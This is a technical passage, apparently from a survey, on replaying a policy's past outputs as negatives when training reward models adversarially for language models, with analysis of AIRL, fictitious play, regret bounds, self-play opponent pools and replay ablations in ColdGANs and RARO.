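This formula does not single out the current policy's probability, so a failure keeps its influence after the policy stops producing it. If two stored samples were equally likely under the past policies and the reward model scores one −4 and the other +1, the second counts $e^5\approx 148$ times as much. A forgotten failure is a stored sample whose score has risen too far, so the method gives it the most weight when it most needs correcting. This resembles the prioritised sampling described earlier, but here the weighting rule follows from the model, and at the optimum $e^r$ matches the expert's distribution.

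Finn and colleagues tested the importance weights on a simple task, a simulated point mass, using 40 demonstrations from four known distributions of paths. Summed over 100 time steps, the KL divergence of the learned paths from the correct distribution was 231 with the true weights for the demonstrations and 273 with estimated weights. Without importance weights, the average path was about right but the spread was much too wide.

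Their policies were Gaussian distributions over paths, whose probabilities take little compute to calculate. Both earlier difficulties return with long text. A difference of 10 in score again changes the weight by a factor of 22,000, and calculating the denominator means scoring every answer with every contributing checkpoint.

### Discriminators that contain the policy's probability

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the policy's own probability into the discriminator. Their method, AIRL, applies the formula to single actions, but the algebra is the same for whole responses:

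$$D(y)=\frac{e^{f(y)}}{e^{f(y)}+\pi_t(y)}$$

Training the AIRL discriminator changes only $f$, since $\pi_t(y)$ comes from the current policy. Under latest-only training, the optimal $D$ is $p_E/(p_E+\pi_t)$, which requires $e^f=p_E$. The target for $f$ is therefore $\log p_E$, which stays the same as the policy changes, whereas an ordinary discriminator's optimal output depends on the policy. The policy's reward in AIRL is $f-\log\pi_t$, which is the same for every output when the policy matches the expert.

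This design offers a way to have replay without the bias. If the negatives come from the mixture, the discriminator should contain the mixture's probability:

$$D(y)=\frac{e^{f(y)}}{e^{f(y)}+m(y)}$$

The optimum is again $e^f=p_E$, although failures the policy has stopped producing now count at full weight in the loss. The policy then trains on the reward $f-\log\pi_t$, where $\pi_t$ is its current probability of the output. In the list example, $f$ is $\log 0.5$ for both lists and paragraphs, so the reward is zero for both when the policy writes each half the time.

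Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead draws negatives from a replay buffer and inserts the current policy's probability. The optimum of that combination is

$$f=\log p_E+\log\frac{\pi_t}{m}$$

When the policy matches the expert in the list example, $f$ is −0.96 for lists and −0.34 for paragraphs instead of −0.69 for both. $f$ also changes whenever the policy does, so it no longer has a fixed target. Subtracting $\log\pi_t$ from $f$ gives $\log(p_E/m)$, the same biased reward an ordinary discriminator would give.

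Orsini and colleagues found that adding the current policy's log-probability to the discriminator significantly hurt performance, mainly with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains the policy on replayed data. The mismatch between $\pi_t$ and $m$ could contribute to the drop. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the discriminator buffers were the same sizes in their runs with PPO, which trains the policy on nearly current data.

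Inserting $m$ correctly takes a lot of compute for a language model, because the log-probability stored with each answer covers only the checkpoint that wrote it, while $m$ averages over all the checkpoints in the history. With 50 checkpoints, each answer and each demonstration needs 50 scores. Training one extra model to imitate the whole buffer would give an approximate $h$ with a single score per answer, but its errors would directly affect $f$.

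Scale is also a problem, because a 500-token answer may have a log-probability of −200, and $f$ must come within a few units of $\log p_E$ for the discriminator to be informative. Fu and colleagues tested a version of AIRL that works on whole trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. On a simulated four-legged robot it scored 461, against 1,239 for AIRL on single actions and 1,359 for GAIL. On Half-Cheetah, a running robot, it scored −671, against 1,840 for AIRL on single actions. Fu and colleagues attribute the low scores to high variance and overfitting. A reward for a whole answer resembles the trajectory version, so AIRL would probably have to work token by token, which would bring back the length incentives that per-token rewards create.

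### Evidence from control tasks

Fu and colleagues give the clearest example of replay meant to prevent forgetting. They explain in an appendix that the learned reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy. A reward saved at the end of training is then hard to optimise from scratch, because a new policy starts with behaviour that the reward model no longer scores correctly. To reduce this forgetting, they train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations.

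"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" did not compare replay with training on only the latest policy's samples, but its transfer tests show that replay alone was not enough to learn a reward that transfers. In these tests, a reward learned from a four-legged robot was saved and used to train a new policy after two of the robot's legs were disabled. AIRL with a state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward. The trajectory version scored −43, even though it also used a state-only reward and the same 20 iterations of negatives.

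Finn and colleagues kept every sample they drew, for a different reason: trials on a physical robot are slow, and old samples help to estimate the sum over possible behaviours. After 90 samples, their method placed a dish in a rack in every test, while an earlier method that drew all its samples from one fixed distribution always failed with 100. In simulation, giving the fixed-distribution methods more samples generally did not help. These results support refreshing the samples, but they do not show how much the old samples contributed compared with the new ones.

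Keeping everything also did not guarantee a reusable reward. When the robot poured almonds into a cup, policies trained together with the reward succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for policies trained afterwards on the saved reward for new cup positions. Forgetting may not be the cause, since the new positions also required the reward to generalise. Finn and colleagues attribute the problem to a reward that explains the demonstrations only locally.

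Discriminator-Actor-Critic uses replay to reduce interaction with the environment. GAIL can learn from as few as 200 expert transitions (single steps of behaviour), but may need 25 million from the policy. Kostrikov and colleagues report that Discriminator-Actor-Critic cuts the number of interactions by a factor of 10 on average. The algorithm trains both the policy and the discriminator on replayed data, so it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from the discriminator's replay. Off-policy AIRL combines the two kinds of replay in the same way and for the same purpose.

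This combination makes the discriminator's accuracy on old behaviour matter more than it does in GRPO. Whenever Discriminator-Actor-Critic takes an old transition from the buffer to train the policy, the latest discriminator scores it again. If the discriminator no longer scores that transition correctly, the policy immediately receives a wrong reward. GRPO scores only current answers, so such an error has no effect until the policy produces the old failure again. A large buffer may therefore be more valuable in these control methods than in language-model training.

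*AMP* (2021), from the same line of work, trains simulated characters to move in the style of recorded motion clips. Its main comparison is with methods that track a chosen clip, and the quality of motion was comparable. That result supports adversarial imitation in general, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of old negatives.

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) came closer to testing replay in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*. They describe AIRL as training its discriminator on only the latest rollout, whereas Fu and colleagues report using 20 iterations in their appendix. Tucker and colleagues considered the 1,024 time steps in each of their own rollouts too few, so they used the last $k$ rollouts as negatives to reduce overfitting and variance. They compared small and large sets of negatives in two games, with eight expert trajectories for each game.

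In Catcher, where a paddle catches falling blocks, the larger set improved performance more than any other change tested, and the best variants came close to the expert, though results varied a lot between runs. In Enduro, a racing game, the basic version with the small set scored zero, the same as a random policy. With the larger set it scored some points, but far fewer than the expert's 400 or more.

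The larger set contained more negatives, some of them older, and the policy trained for $k$ steps between discriminator updates instead of one. Any of these three changes could have helped, but a separate test suggests that the number of examples mattered. Tucker and colleagues showed the discriminator new trajectories from the same expert and counted how often it mistook them for the policy's. A larger dataset drastically reduced this error, so part of the benefit came from the discriminator no longer memorising the demonstrations it had seen. More answers from the current policy might do the same.

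Orsini and colleagues provide the largest comparison. In their main experiment, they trained more than 250,000 agents with randomly chosen settings on ten simulated robot tasks. The discriminator drew its negatives uniformly from a first-in-first-out buffer of 300,000, 1 million or 3 million transitions. The largest buffer had the highest 95th percentile of performance, which estimates what a developer could reach after trying about 13 random settings.

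This is good evidence that negatives can be very old without ruining imitation in these tasks. When a buffer of 3 million is full, the latest 1,000 transitions make up only 0.03% of it, so α is close to zero. But even the smallest buffer held a long history, and no agent used latest-only training, so the experiment compares amounts of history and can't show that some history is better than none. It also didn't measure whether the discriminators remembered old failures, so the larger buffers may have helped by reducing overfitting instead.

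These results were also unlikely to reveal the bias from old negatives. Orsini and colleagues scored agents by the environment's reward, averaged over training. If two gaits are equally fast, a policy that uses them in the wrong proportions still scores as well. Most of the demonstrations also came from trained agents, which tend to behave more uniformly than people. Expert answers to an open question vary much more, and users would notice if a model almost stopped writing lists. The success of tiny values of α on robots is therefore weak evidence for using them with text.

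### Choosing the current share

Without direct evidence from control tasks, a moderate value such as α = 0.75 seems a reasonable starting point based on the arithmetic. Errors in the history's proportions then shift the policy by a third of their size, and a new failure loses at most 0.3 of its log-odds penalty. In a batch of 256 negatives, 64 would come from the history. A failure that makes up 2% of the history would appear in about 73% of batches, compared with 92% for α = 0.5. Neither value of α is enough for rare failures, and sampling those failures more often is better than increasing the share of the whole history.

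The accuracy table from the earlier test shows when to lower α. If the reward model still loses accuracy on old failures, the batch needs more of them. To check for bias, the developer measures how often the expert, the history and the current policy use some acceptable style, such as bulleted lists. If the expert uses lists in 50% of answers, the history in 80% and the policy in 30%, the policy has overshot in the direction that the formula predicts. Raising α should bring the policy's rate back up toward the expert's. If it stays at 30%, something else is causing the gap.

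A developer may prefer to add old answers to a full batch of current ones instead of replacing any. Adding 128 old answers to 256 current ones gives α = 2/3. If the number of demonstrations stays at 256 and each answer counts equally in the cross-entropy loss, there are 1.5 negatives per demonstration, which lowers every optimal log-odds by $\log 1.5\approx0.41$. This shift does not affect GRPO when each answer gets one score, but it favours shorter answers when each token gets one. Averaging the loss separately over demonstrations and negatives removes the shift.

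The share can also change during a run. Early on, the history and the current policy are similar, so replay adds little benefit or bias. It matters most after the policy has abandoned its first failures, when old and new answers differ sharply. Raising α to 1 towards the end would remove the remaining bias from the reward, and keeping this final phase short would leave the reward model little time to forget. The control studies above did not test such a schedule. If the reward model will be reused after the run, its training should include the old negatives to the end.

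## Training against past policies: what self-play research shows

A program that learns a game by self-play has to practise against some selection of its earlier versions, much as a reward model has to learn from the answers of some selection of past policies. Game theorists have studied this choice since about 1950. They have proved that responding to the opponent's whole history of moves works in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. But the proof covers only the average of all a player's moves, so the latest move can still be bad.

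### Fictitious play

In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, Robinson (1951) studied a procedure George Brown had suggested, which is now called fictitious play. In each round, each player chooses the option that would have done best against all of the opponent's past moves, counted equally.

The table compares answering only the opponent's latest move in rock-paper-scissors with answering all past moves. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. Both players start with rock and follow the same rule, so they always make the same move. If two moves are equally good, they choose the one they did not just play.

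| Round | Answer to latest move | Totals for rock, paper, scissors against all past moves | Answer to all past moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | Rock |
| 2 | Paper | 0, +1, −1 | Paper |
| 3 | Scissors | −1, +1, 0 | Paper |
| 4 | Rock | −2, +1, +1 | Scissors |
| 5 | Paper | −1, 0, +1 | Scissors |
| 6 | Scissors | 0, −1, +1 | Scissors |
| 7 | Rock | +1, −2, +1 | Rock |
| 8 | Paper | +1, −1, 0 | Rock |
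| 9 | Scissors | +1, 0, −1 | Rock |
| 10 | Rock | +1, +1, −2 | Paper |

Under both rules, the moves rotate forever. Under fictitious play, the runs stay three rounds long, and the share of each move approaches one third, which is the solution of the game. Answering the latest move also produces equal shares, but they match the solution only by coincidence. If rock's win over scissors were worth 2 points, the solution would be half paper, a quarter rock and a quarter scissors. Players who answer the latest move would still use each move a third of the time, and an opponent who always chose rock would win an average of a third of a point per round against that mix. Under fictitious play, the shares would approach the new solution.

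History matters more when one option does fairly well against all the others. If the original game has a fourth move that beats each of the other three by 0.3 points, players who answer the latest move never use it, because the right counter always scores 1. Under fictitious play, the fourth move's total by round 5 is 1.2, compared with 1 for scissors, so both players choose it from then on. The honest answer plays a similar role in the earlier example with three failures.

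Robinson proved that fictitious play solves every finite two-player zero-sum game. Over the rounds, the most that anyone could win against a player's average past play approaches the value of the game, which is what each side can secure with perfect play. The proof works up from small games to larger ones. If every option was the best answer at some point in a long stretch of rounds, the options' total payoffs cannot have drifted far apart, because each total changes by a limited amount per round. If some option was never the best answer during that stretch, the players were in effect playing a smaller game without it, and the theorem already holds for that game.

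Robinson's proof works whether the players move simultaneously or take turns, as the policy and the reward model do. In numerical examples, play seemed to converge faster when the players took turns. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's own version differed from the textbook one in the order in which players update their beliefs.

Fictitious play can converge extremely slowly. For a game with ten options per side, the classical bound on the error shrinks as $t^{-1/18}$ after $t$ rounds, so halving the bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, under which halving the error takes only four times as many. Wang (2025) disproved this in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* with a ten-by-ten game in which the error shrinks no faster than $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence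 of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. Karlin's rate does hold for some families of games, including a generalised rock-paper-scissors, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026). A language model has far more than ten possible answers to a prompt, so these theorems give no useful estimate of how long training should take.

Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play may never converge. In an example that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The first scores a point if the choices match. The second scores a point by answering 1 with 3, 2 with 1, or 3 with 2. Neither scores in the other three combinations, so one player's loss is not always the other's gain. The solution is for both to choose at random, but fictitious play cycles through the six scoring combinations in a fixed order. It eventually stays on each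 combination about 1.47 times as long as on the one before, which makes each full cycle about ten times as long as the last. As a result, the proportion of rounds in which each player has chosen each number never settles.

The adversarial loop is exactly zero-sum if the reward model minimises the cross-entropy and the policy's reward is $-\log(1-D)$. It is no longer exactly zero-sum if the reward is $\log D$, or if GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Robinson's theorem then no longer guarantees convergence, though training may still converge.

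### A guarantee for learned rewards

In fictitious play, both players respond to their opponent's past strategies. In reward learning, it is enough for the reward model to train on the policy's past outputs, provided that the policy trains to its optimum in every round.

Let $U(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]$ be the expert's lead over policy $\pi$ under the reward function $f$. In round $t$, the reward model settles on $f_t$, chosen from a fixed class of functions, and the policy $\pi_t$ then maximises it. The reward model's regret over $T$ rounds is the extra lead that the best single function, picked with hindsight, would have found:

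$$R_T=\max_f\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(\pi_t,f)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(\pi_t,f_t)$$

The guarantee takes three lines.

1. $U(\pi_t,f_t)\le 0$, because the best policy for $f_t$ scores at least as well on it as the expert does.
2. $\max_f\sum_t U(\pi_t,f)\le R_T$, from line 1 and the definition of regret.
3. $\max_f U(\bar\pi,f)\le R_T/T$, where $\bar\pi$ answers each prompt with one of the $T$ policies chosen at random.

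The average policy is therefore within $R_T/T$ of the expert under every reward function in the class. If the regret is $2\sqrt{T}$, the gap is at most 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. The same steps work for the cross-entropy with the reward $-\log(1-D)$. In that case, even the best discriminator for the average policy has a loss within $R_T/T$ of $2\log 2$, the loss of a discriminator that cannot tell the policy from the expert.

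*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) turns this argument into an algorithm. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown, nonnegative weights. Each round trains a policy on the current weights and measures how well it does on each feature. The algorithm then multiplies each feature's weight by a factor, which is smaller when the policy did better on that feature relative to the expert. This shifts weight toward the features on which the policies have lagged.

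Suppose one feature measures how free an answer is of padding. If early policies pad their answers and later ones match the expert on every feature, all the weights shrink by the same factor, so the penalty for padding stays the same relative to the other weights. The weights therefore reflect every past policy, though the algorithm stores only one number per feature. A neural reward model has no such compact summary, so it needs the old answers themselves.

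The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. In a task with a single decision and features between −1 and 1, Syed and Schapire's bound requires about 2,070 rounds with 100 features, and about 2,380 with 200, to get within 0.3 of the expert. But each round includes training a policy until it is nearly optimal, which for a language model could be a whole reinforcement-learning run.

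The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The policy can score as well as the expert under every reward function it is given. If it falls short by up to 0.05 each time, the bound rises by 0.05.
- The reward model can keep its regret low. Standard methods guarantee this for convex problems, and training a neural network is not one.
- The demonstrations are numerous enough to estimate the expert's average score accurately.
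- The reward that people care about belongs to the class.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, by Paul Christiano on Arbital, describes a policy that cannot fully imitate an expert. In a video game, the human expert sometimes collects a star, which the program cannot learn to do. A reward model may then learn that collecting a star identifies the human, and a program trained on that reward may try to collect stars and score few points, even if it could otherwise have played as well as the human. Replaying the program's past outputs as negative examples would not help, because collecting a star distinguishes the human from every version of the program.

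### Why low regret leads to replay

Grnarova and colleagues (2017), in *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks*, bring regret into the study of GANs. They note that many low-regret methods are instances of one algorithm, follow-the-regularised-leader. For a reward model, it chooses

$$f_t=\arg\max_f\Big[\sum_{s<t}U(\pi_s,f)-\lambda\,\Omega(f)\Big]$$

where $\Omega$ penalises extreme reward functions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum equals $(t-1)\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{h}[f]\big)$, where $h$ is an equal mixture of all the earlier policies. So the algorithm trains the reward model to separate the demonstrations from a uniform sample of all past negatives, with a regulariser added. Without the regulariser, the best function can jump from one extreme to another after each round, and the regret can then grow in proportion to $T$, which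 makes the bound useless.

Christiano recommends the same approach. He warns that a classifier trained only against the imitator's current strategy could cycle indefinitely, and suggests training against all the strategies so far with equal weight, plus a regulariser that rewards unpredictable play. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 inverse reinforcement learning method already separated the expert from every policy found so far.

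In round 101 of this algorithm, the newest policy supplies just 1% of the negatives, so the guarantee does not cover a fixed current share such as the α = 0.75 suggested earlier. The two recommendations differ because the fixed share is for improving the current policy and the algorithm is for improving the average policy. The overcorrection in the bulleted-list example is a bias if only the current policy matters, but it corrects the average policy by offsetting earlier ones.

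### The average policy and the last one

A small example shows how bad the last policy can be. Suppose the expert writes 300 tokens, the policy can write 200 to 400, and the reward is the length times a preference $f$. The reward model sets $f$ to a small negative multiple of the policy's total excess over the expert so far. The policy first writes 350 tokens, so the total excess is +50, $f$ is slightly negative, and the best response is 200 tokens. That brings the total to −50, so $f$ becomes positive and the best response becomes 400. The policy then alternates between 200 and 400 forever.

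After 100 rounds, the average length is 299.5 tokens, almost exactly the expert's, but every answer since the first has been 100 tokens off. Making $f$ smaller does not help, because even a slight preference makes an extreme length the best response. The result also depends on the reward class. The average policy matches the expert under every reward proportional to length, even though none of its answers has the right length. A class that included a reward peaking at 300 tokens would reveal the difference.

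Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) observe in *Of Moments and Matching* that a policy trained to its optimum against each new reward will typically not settle, and that using the average of all the policies is inconvenient. To avoid both problems, they add an entropy bonus to the policy's objective, which rewards varied behaviour, so that a slight change in the reward changes the policy only slightly. They then train one final policy on the average of all the reward functions and prove that it is close to a solution of the original game. The bonus should steady the policy much as a penalty for moving away from a reference model does.

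The alternative is to use the whole mixture of checkpoints, as AILBoost does, including any that padded their outputs. Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in the mixture must satisfy the guarantee on its own. But the true reward is unknown, so finding that policy requires an independent way to judge the policies.

Swamy and colleagues also built a practical algorithm, AdRIL, that uses the pooled behaviour of all past policies as negative examples. In its simplest form, after $k$ rounds, the reward is 1 for behaviour in the demonstrations, proportional to $-1/k$ for earlier behaviour that differs from them, and 0 for everything else. The penalty for a failure seen in only one round therefore shrinks as training continues, which is the dilution described earlier.

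On two simulated robots, with five runs of each method, AdRIL did better than GAIL, which uses only the latest negatives. It also avoided the collapse seen in SQIL, which in effect never updates its reward. This supports refreshing the reward, as does Ye and colleagues' result with a frozen reward model. It is weaker evidence for the value of old negatives, because AdRIL also computes the reward differently from GAIL and trains the policy on replayed data. The results were sensitive to how often the reward changed. Swamy and colleagues tried six intervals between 1,250 and 50,000 steps and chose the one with the most stable updates.

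### Past opponents in game-playing programs

In 1997, Rosin and Belew introduced a "hall of fame" for programs that evolve by competing with one another. It saves good individuals from earlier generations, and new individuals compete against these as well as current opponents. They tested it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, alongside a method for choosing a strong and varied set of opponents. The equivalent for a reward model would be to store only the highest-scoring answers from each round. This saves space but, like prioritised sampling, it also favours the policy's best answers.

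Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) directly compared training against different amounts of history in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. They trained simulated robots to wrestle in a sumo ring, drawing each opponent uniformly from versions $\delta v$ to $v$, where $v$ is the latest version. With $\delta=1$ the opponent is always the latest version, and with $\delta=0$ it can be any version. They trained robots with $\delta$ set to 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, then matched them against each other. The robots trained only against the latest version did worst.

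Unlike a first-in-first-out buffer, this window lengthens as training goes on. With $\delta=0.5$, opponents from iteration 100 remain available until iteration 200, and those from iteration 1,000 remain until iteration 2,000. With $\delta=0.8$, they remain until iterations 125 and 1,250. A strategy abandoned early still drops out eventually unless $\delta$ is 0.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the value of very old opponents depends on the robot's body. An untrained four-legged robot is a good opponent in a small ring, but an untrained humanoid cannot stand and loses within a few steps. Stored answers also vary in usefulness. Gibberish from the start of a run probably teaches a reward model little after the first few hundred steps, while fluent padding may remain a useful negative example throughout.

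Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest parameters and 20% against past versions. They included past versions to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against other opponents because it needs only a few strategies to beat its immediate predecessor. A policy forgets in this way for the same reason as a reward model that sees only current answers.

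OpenAI Five also favoured past versions that it could not yet beat reliably. Each of $N$ past versions has a quality score. When the current agent defeats a version, that version's score drops by $0.01/(Np)$, where $p$ is the probability of drawing it as an opponent. With 100 past versions, one drawn 1% of the time loses 0.01 per defeat, and one drawn 0.1% of the time loses 0.1. Dividing by $p$ makes up for how rarely some versions are drawn, so the scores of all versions that keep losing fall at the same average rate. While the agent improves quickly, old versions get very low scores, and when progress slows, the agent plays a wider variety of past versions.

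*AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey, credits this mix with making OpenAI Five robust to many kinds of opponent. That is plausible, but the 80/20 split was used in one successful program, and we can't tell from that how 95/5 or 50/50 would have done. The split is close to α = 0.75, but the similarity is not evidence for either number.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, went further in 2019 with a league of agents. Frozen copies of past agents stayed in the league, current agents played more often against opponents they tended to lose to, and some members trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Both programs chose opponents much as prioritised replay chooses negatives. This approach carries less risk in a game, because a past opponent that still wins is a real test of a player.

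### Varying the history in Digital Red Queen

The most informative test of history length is *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), which evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small assembly programs called warriors share one memory and try to crash each other. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the first warriors and proposed changes to them, and an evolutionary search kept the best warrior of each type. In each round, the search looked for a warrior that did well in a battle against the winners of the last $K$ rounds.

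Training against a single fixed opponent gave narrow results. Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human programs, but the average warrior beat or tied only 27.9%. Each had learned what worked against one opponent, much like a frozen reward model.

They then ran 96 lineages for many rounds with different values of $K$. They measured cycling by counting triplets of winners in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Raising $K$ from 1 to 10 reduced the number of these triplets by 77%, in a setting much more complex than rock-paper-scissors.

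The 77% figure needs careful interpretation, though. A triplet is three warriors in a rock-paper-scissors relation, which makes cycling possible but does not show that a lineage returned to an old strategy. Changing $K$ also changed the number of warriors in each battle, so the cause could be the larger number of opponents rather than their age. A run with ten current opponents from the same round would have separated these two explanations. Every search also started from all the previous winners, whatever the value of $K$, so even with $K=1$ the search could reuse old code, although it tested new warriors against only the latest winner.

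Progress did not require longer histories, since the share of unseen human programs that a warrior could beat or tie rose over the rounds at every value of $K$, including 1. Kumar and colleagues infer that even a small set of opponents can push warriors towards general strategies if the set keeps changing. A reward model trained only on the latest answers may likewise improve overall while losing some of what it had learned, so a rising average score would not rule out forgetting.

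### What carries over to reward models

Reward learning has a fixed target that ordinary games lack, the expert demonstrations. A self-play program can measure its strength only against other players, and if they all drift towards odd strategies, that measure shifts with them. The demonstrations stay the same for the whole run, so half of the reward model's training data never goes out of date. The solution, a policy that answers as the expert does, is also known in advance.

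Past outputs should also be easier for a reward model to use than past opponents are for a player. No move in rock-paper-scissors beats all three moves, so a player who remembers every past opponent still has to compromise. A reward model can give low scores to padding, refusals and repetition at once, as long as it can distinguish each of them from the demonstrations. Results from games may therefore understate how much replay can reduce forgetting. They are a poor guide to the bias that good answers in the history introduce, because a player loses nothing by beating a good opponent.

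Reward models also need less storage to train against past policies than game-playing programs do. In a game, an old opponent has to respond to new moves, so the program must save the old policy and run it. A reward model can score stored answers directly, and text takes far less space than saved policies. A league like AlphaStar's would require training several language models at the same time, which is hard to justify when stored text can supply the same negatives.

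The theory is hard to apply mainly because a training step changes the policy much less than a round does. Fictitious play and the regret argument assume that the policy finds its best response in every round. A language model changes only slightly at each step, so the answers from 500 consecutive steps may represent only a few distinct opponents. One advantage of small steps is that the policy cannot jump from 200 tokens to 400, as it does in the length example. But the three-line proof does not cover training with small steps, so whether replay helps the last policy of such a run has to be tested experimentally.

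### Training the policy against past reward models

In fictitious play, the policy would also train against all the past reward models, so its reward would be the average of their scores. For example, a developer might have saved one reward model while the policy was padding its answers, and the current one might have since learned to penalise refusals but forgotten to penalise padding.

| Answer | Saved model | Current model | Average | Minimum |
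|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer | −3 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Curt refusal | +1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Honest answer | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

A policy trained on the current reward model alone would go back to padding, and one trained on the saved reward model alone would refuse. When the two models' scores are averaged, the honest answer scores highest. The current model still doesn't penalize padding, but the saved one does.

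Averaging the scores of several reward models can hide a flaw that only one of them still penalises. If nine of ten models score padding at +1 and one scores it at −3, the average is +0.6, which is higher than the honest answer's score. Taking the minimum avoids this, but then a single mistaken model can give a good answer a low score. Early reward models are likely to make such mistakes, since they learned from crude negatives and may penalise anything that the first policies happened to do often. The models' scores also need a common scale, or the model with the widest spread will dominate the average. One option is to rescale the scores so that every model gives the demonstrations the same mean and spread.

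In Swamy and colleagues' theory, keeping old negatives can be equivalent to keeping old reward models. AdRIL averages the reward updates from every round, and this gives exactly the reward computed from the pooled negatives because each update is a simple sum over examples. Neural networks lack this property, so averaging ten reward models that were each trained on one round is not the same as training one model on all ten rounds. Each of the ten models may give arbitrary scores to failures from the other rounds, and the average would include those scores.

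Another of their algorithms, DAeQuIL, trains the policy against every past discriminator, and each discriminator judges the situations the policy encountered in that discriminator's round. DAeQuIL needs an expert who can say what to do in any situation the policy reaches. For a language model, the expert would have to continue the policy's half-finished answers. DAeQuIL steered a simulated drone through a forest where an earlier method, DAgger, hit a tree. But DAgger also trains on past situations, so training on them does not explain the difference.

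Past reward models cannot replace refreshed ones, because they stop learning when the developer saves them and a policy can find answers that all of them overrate, as Ye and colleagues' policy did with very long answers. They also take more memory and computation than stored text. If the reward models have 7 billion parameters, five saved copies take about 70 gigabytes, and every new answer needs six scores instead of one. To use less computation, a developer can run one or two saved models on a sample of current answers every few hundred steps, without adding their scores to the reward. Answers that an old model scores far lower than the current model does are good candidates for failures that the current model has forgotten how to penalize.

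## What happened when language-model training used replay

Results from language models are mixed. Cai and colleagues found that removing replay lowered their policy's accuracy on maths problems from 41.3% to 35.4%. An earlier text generator did about as well without replay as with it. Ye and colleagues trained only on the latest answers for thousands of steps and saw none of the length drift that a frozen reward model had caused. These experiments used different tasks, models and buffers, so the results may not conflict.

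### A buffer that supplied 1% of the examples

The buffer in ColdGANs, the 2020 text generators described earlier, held only recent outputs and supplied 1% of the reward model's training examples. Scialom and colleagues took the 1% figure from research on language models that learn a series of tasks, where replaying 1% of old data was enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

They added the buffer because their reward models, which estimated the probability that a summary was human-written, did worse on summaries from a checkpoint one epoch earlier than on the current generator's. One reward model, trained on summaries at temperature 0, gave an average probability of 0.17 to the current generator's summaries, 0.26 to the earlier checkpoint's, and 0.79 to human ones. Another, trained on a mix of temperatures, gave 0.24 to the current generator's summaries at temperature 1, 0.36 to the earlier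 checkpoint's, and 0.69 to human ones. Both models could therefore still tell the older summaries from human ones on average.

This experiment shows that a reward model's accuracy can drop on slightly different outputs from the same generator. Replay could help with this as well as with forgetting. The experiment did not test forgetting, because the reward models had trained on samples from the final checkpoint and had never learned to penalise samples from the earlier one.

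Even a 1% buffer could matter. If half of the training examples are negatives, the buffer supplies about 2% of them, so the current share α is 0.98. In the earlier example where padding fills 20% of the history, this would lower the ideal log-odds for padding from +2.3 to −1.4. In practice, a batch of 256 negatives would contain about five stored answers, one of them padded. Once the policy had stopped padding for longer than the buffer's window, the buffer would hold no padded answers.

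Scialom and colleagues then trained their best configuration without the buffer. The policy had 60 million parameters and learned to write questions about a passage and to summarise news articles. BLEU and ROUGE measure how much the model's wording overlaps with a human reference, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Questions, BLEU-1 | Questions, BLEU-4 | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Summaries, BLEU-4 |
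|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47.72 | 19.65 | 40.37 | 15.94 |
| ColdGAN with replay | 48.50 | 20.55 | 40.61 | 16.86 |
| ColdGAN without replay | 48.93 | 20.52 | 40.44 | 16.72 |
| Adversarial training at temperature 1 | 46.44 | 18.84 | 36.42 | 13.23 |

Removing replay improved one score and slightly lowered the other three. Over ten training runs of the full method, the average BLEU-4 had a standard deviation of less than 0.09, so the difference of 0.03 on questions is well within the variation between runs. The way the policy sampled its answers had a much larger effect. ColdGANs favour likely words during training, which raised BLEU-4 on questions by 1.7 points over ordinary sampling at temperature 1.

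The ablation suggests that this buffer did little to improve the final text. It is weaker evidence about larger buffers or longer histories, and the scores cannot show whether the policy cycled during training.

### A larger benefit on maths problems

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), uses far more history. One language model serves as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, which is RARO's reward model, it receives the question with one answer from the expert and one from the policy, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

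The main ablation used DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 maths problems, and trained both the critic and the policy with GRPO. The critic received a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for picking the policy's answer, so it did best to declare a tie whenever its chance of picking correctly was below 55%. The policy received 1 if the critic picked its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

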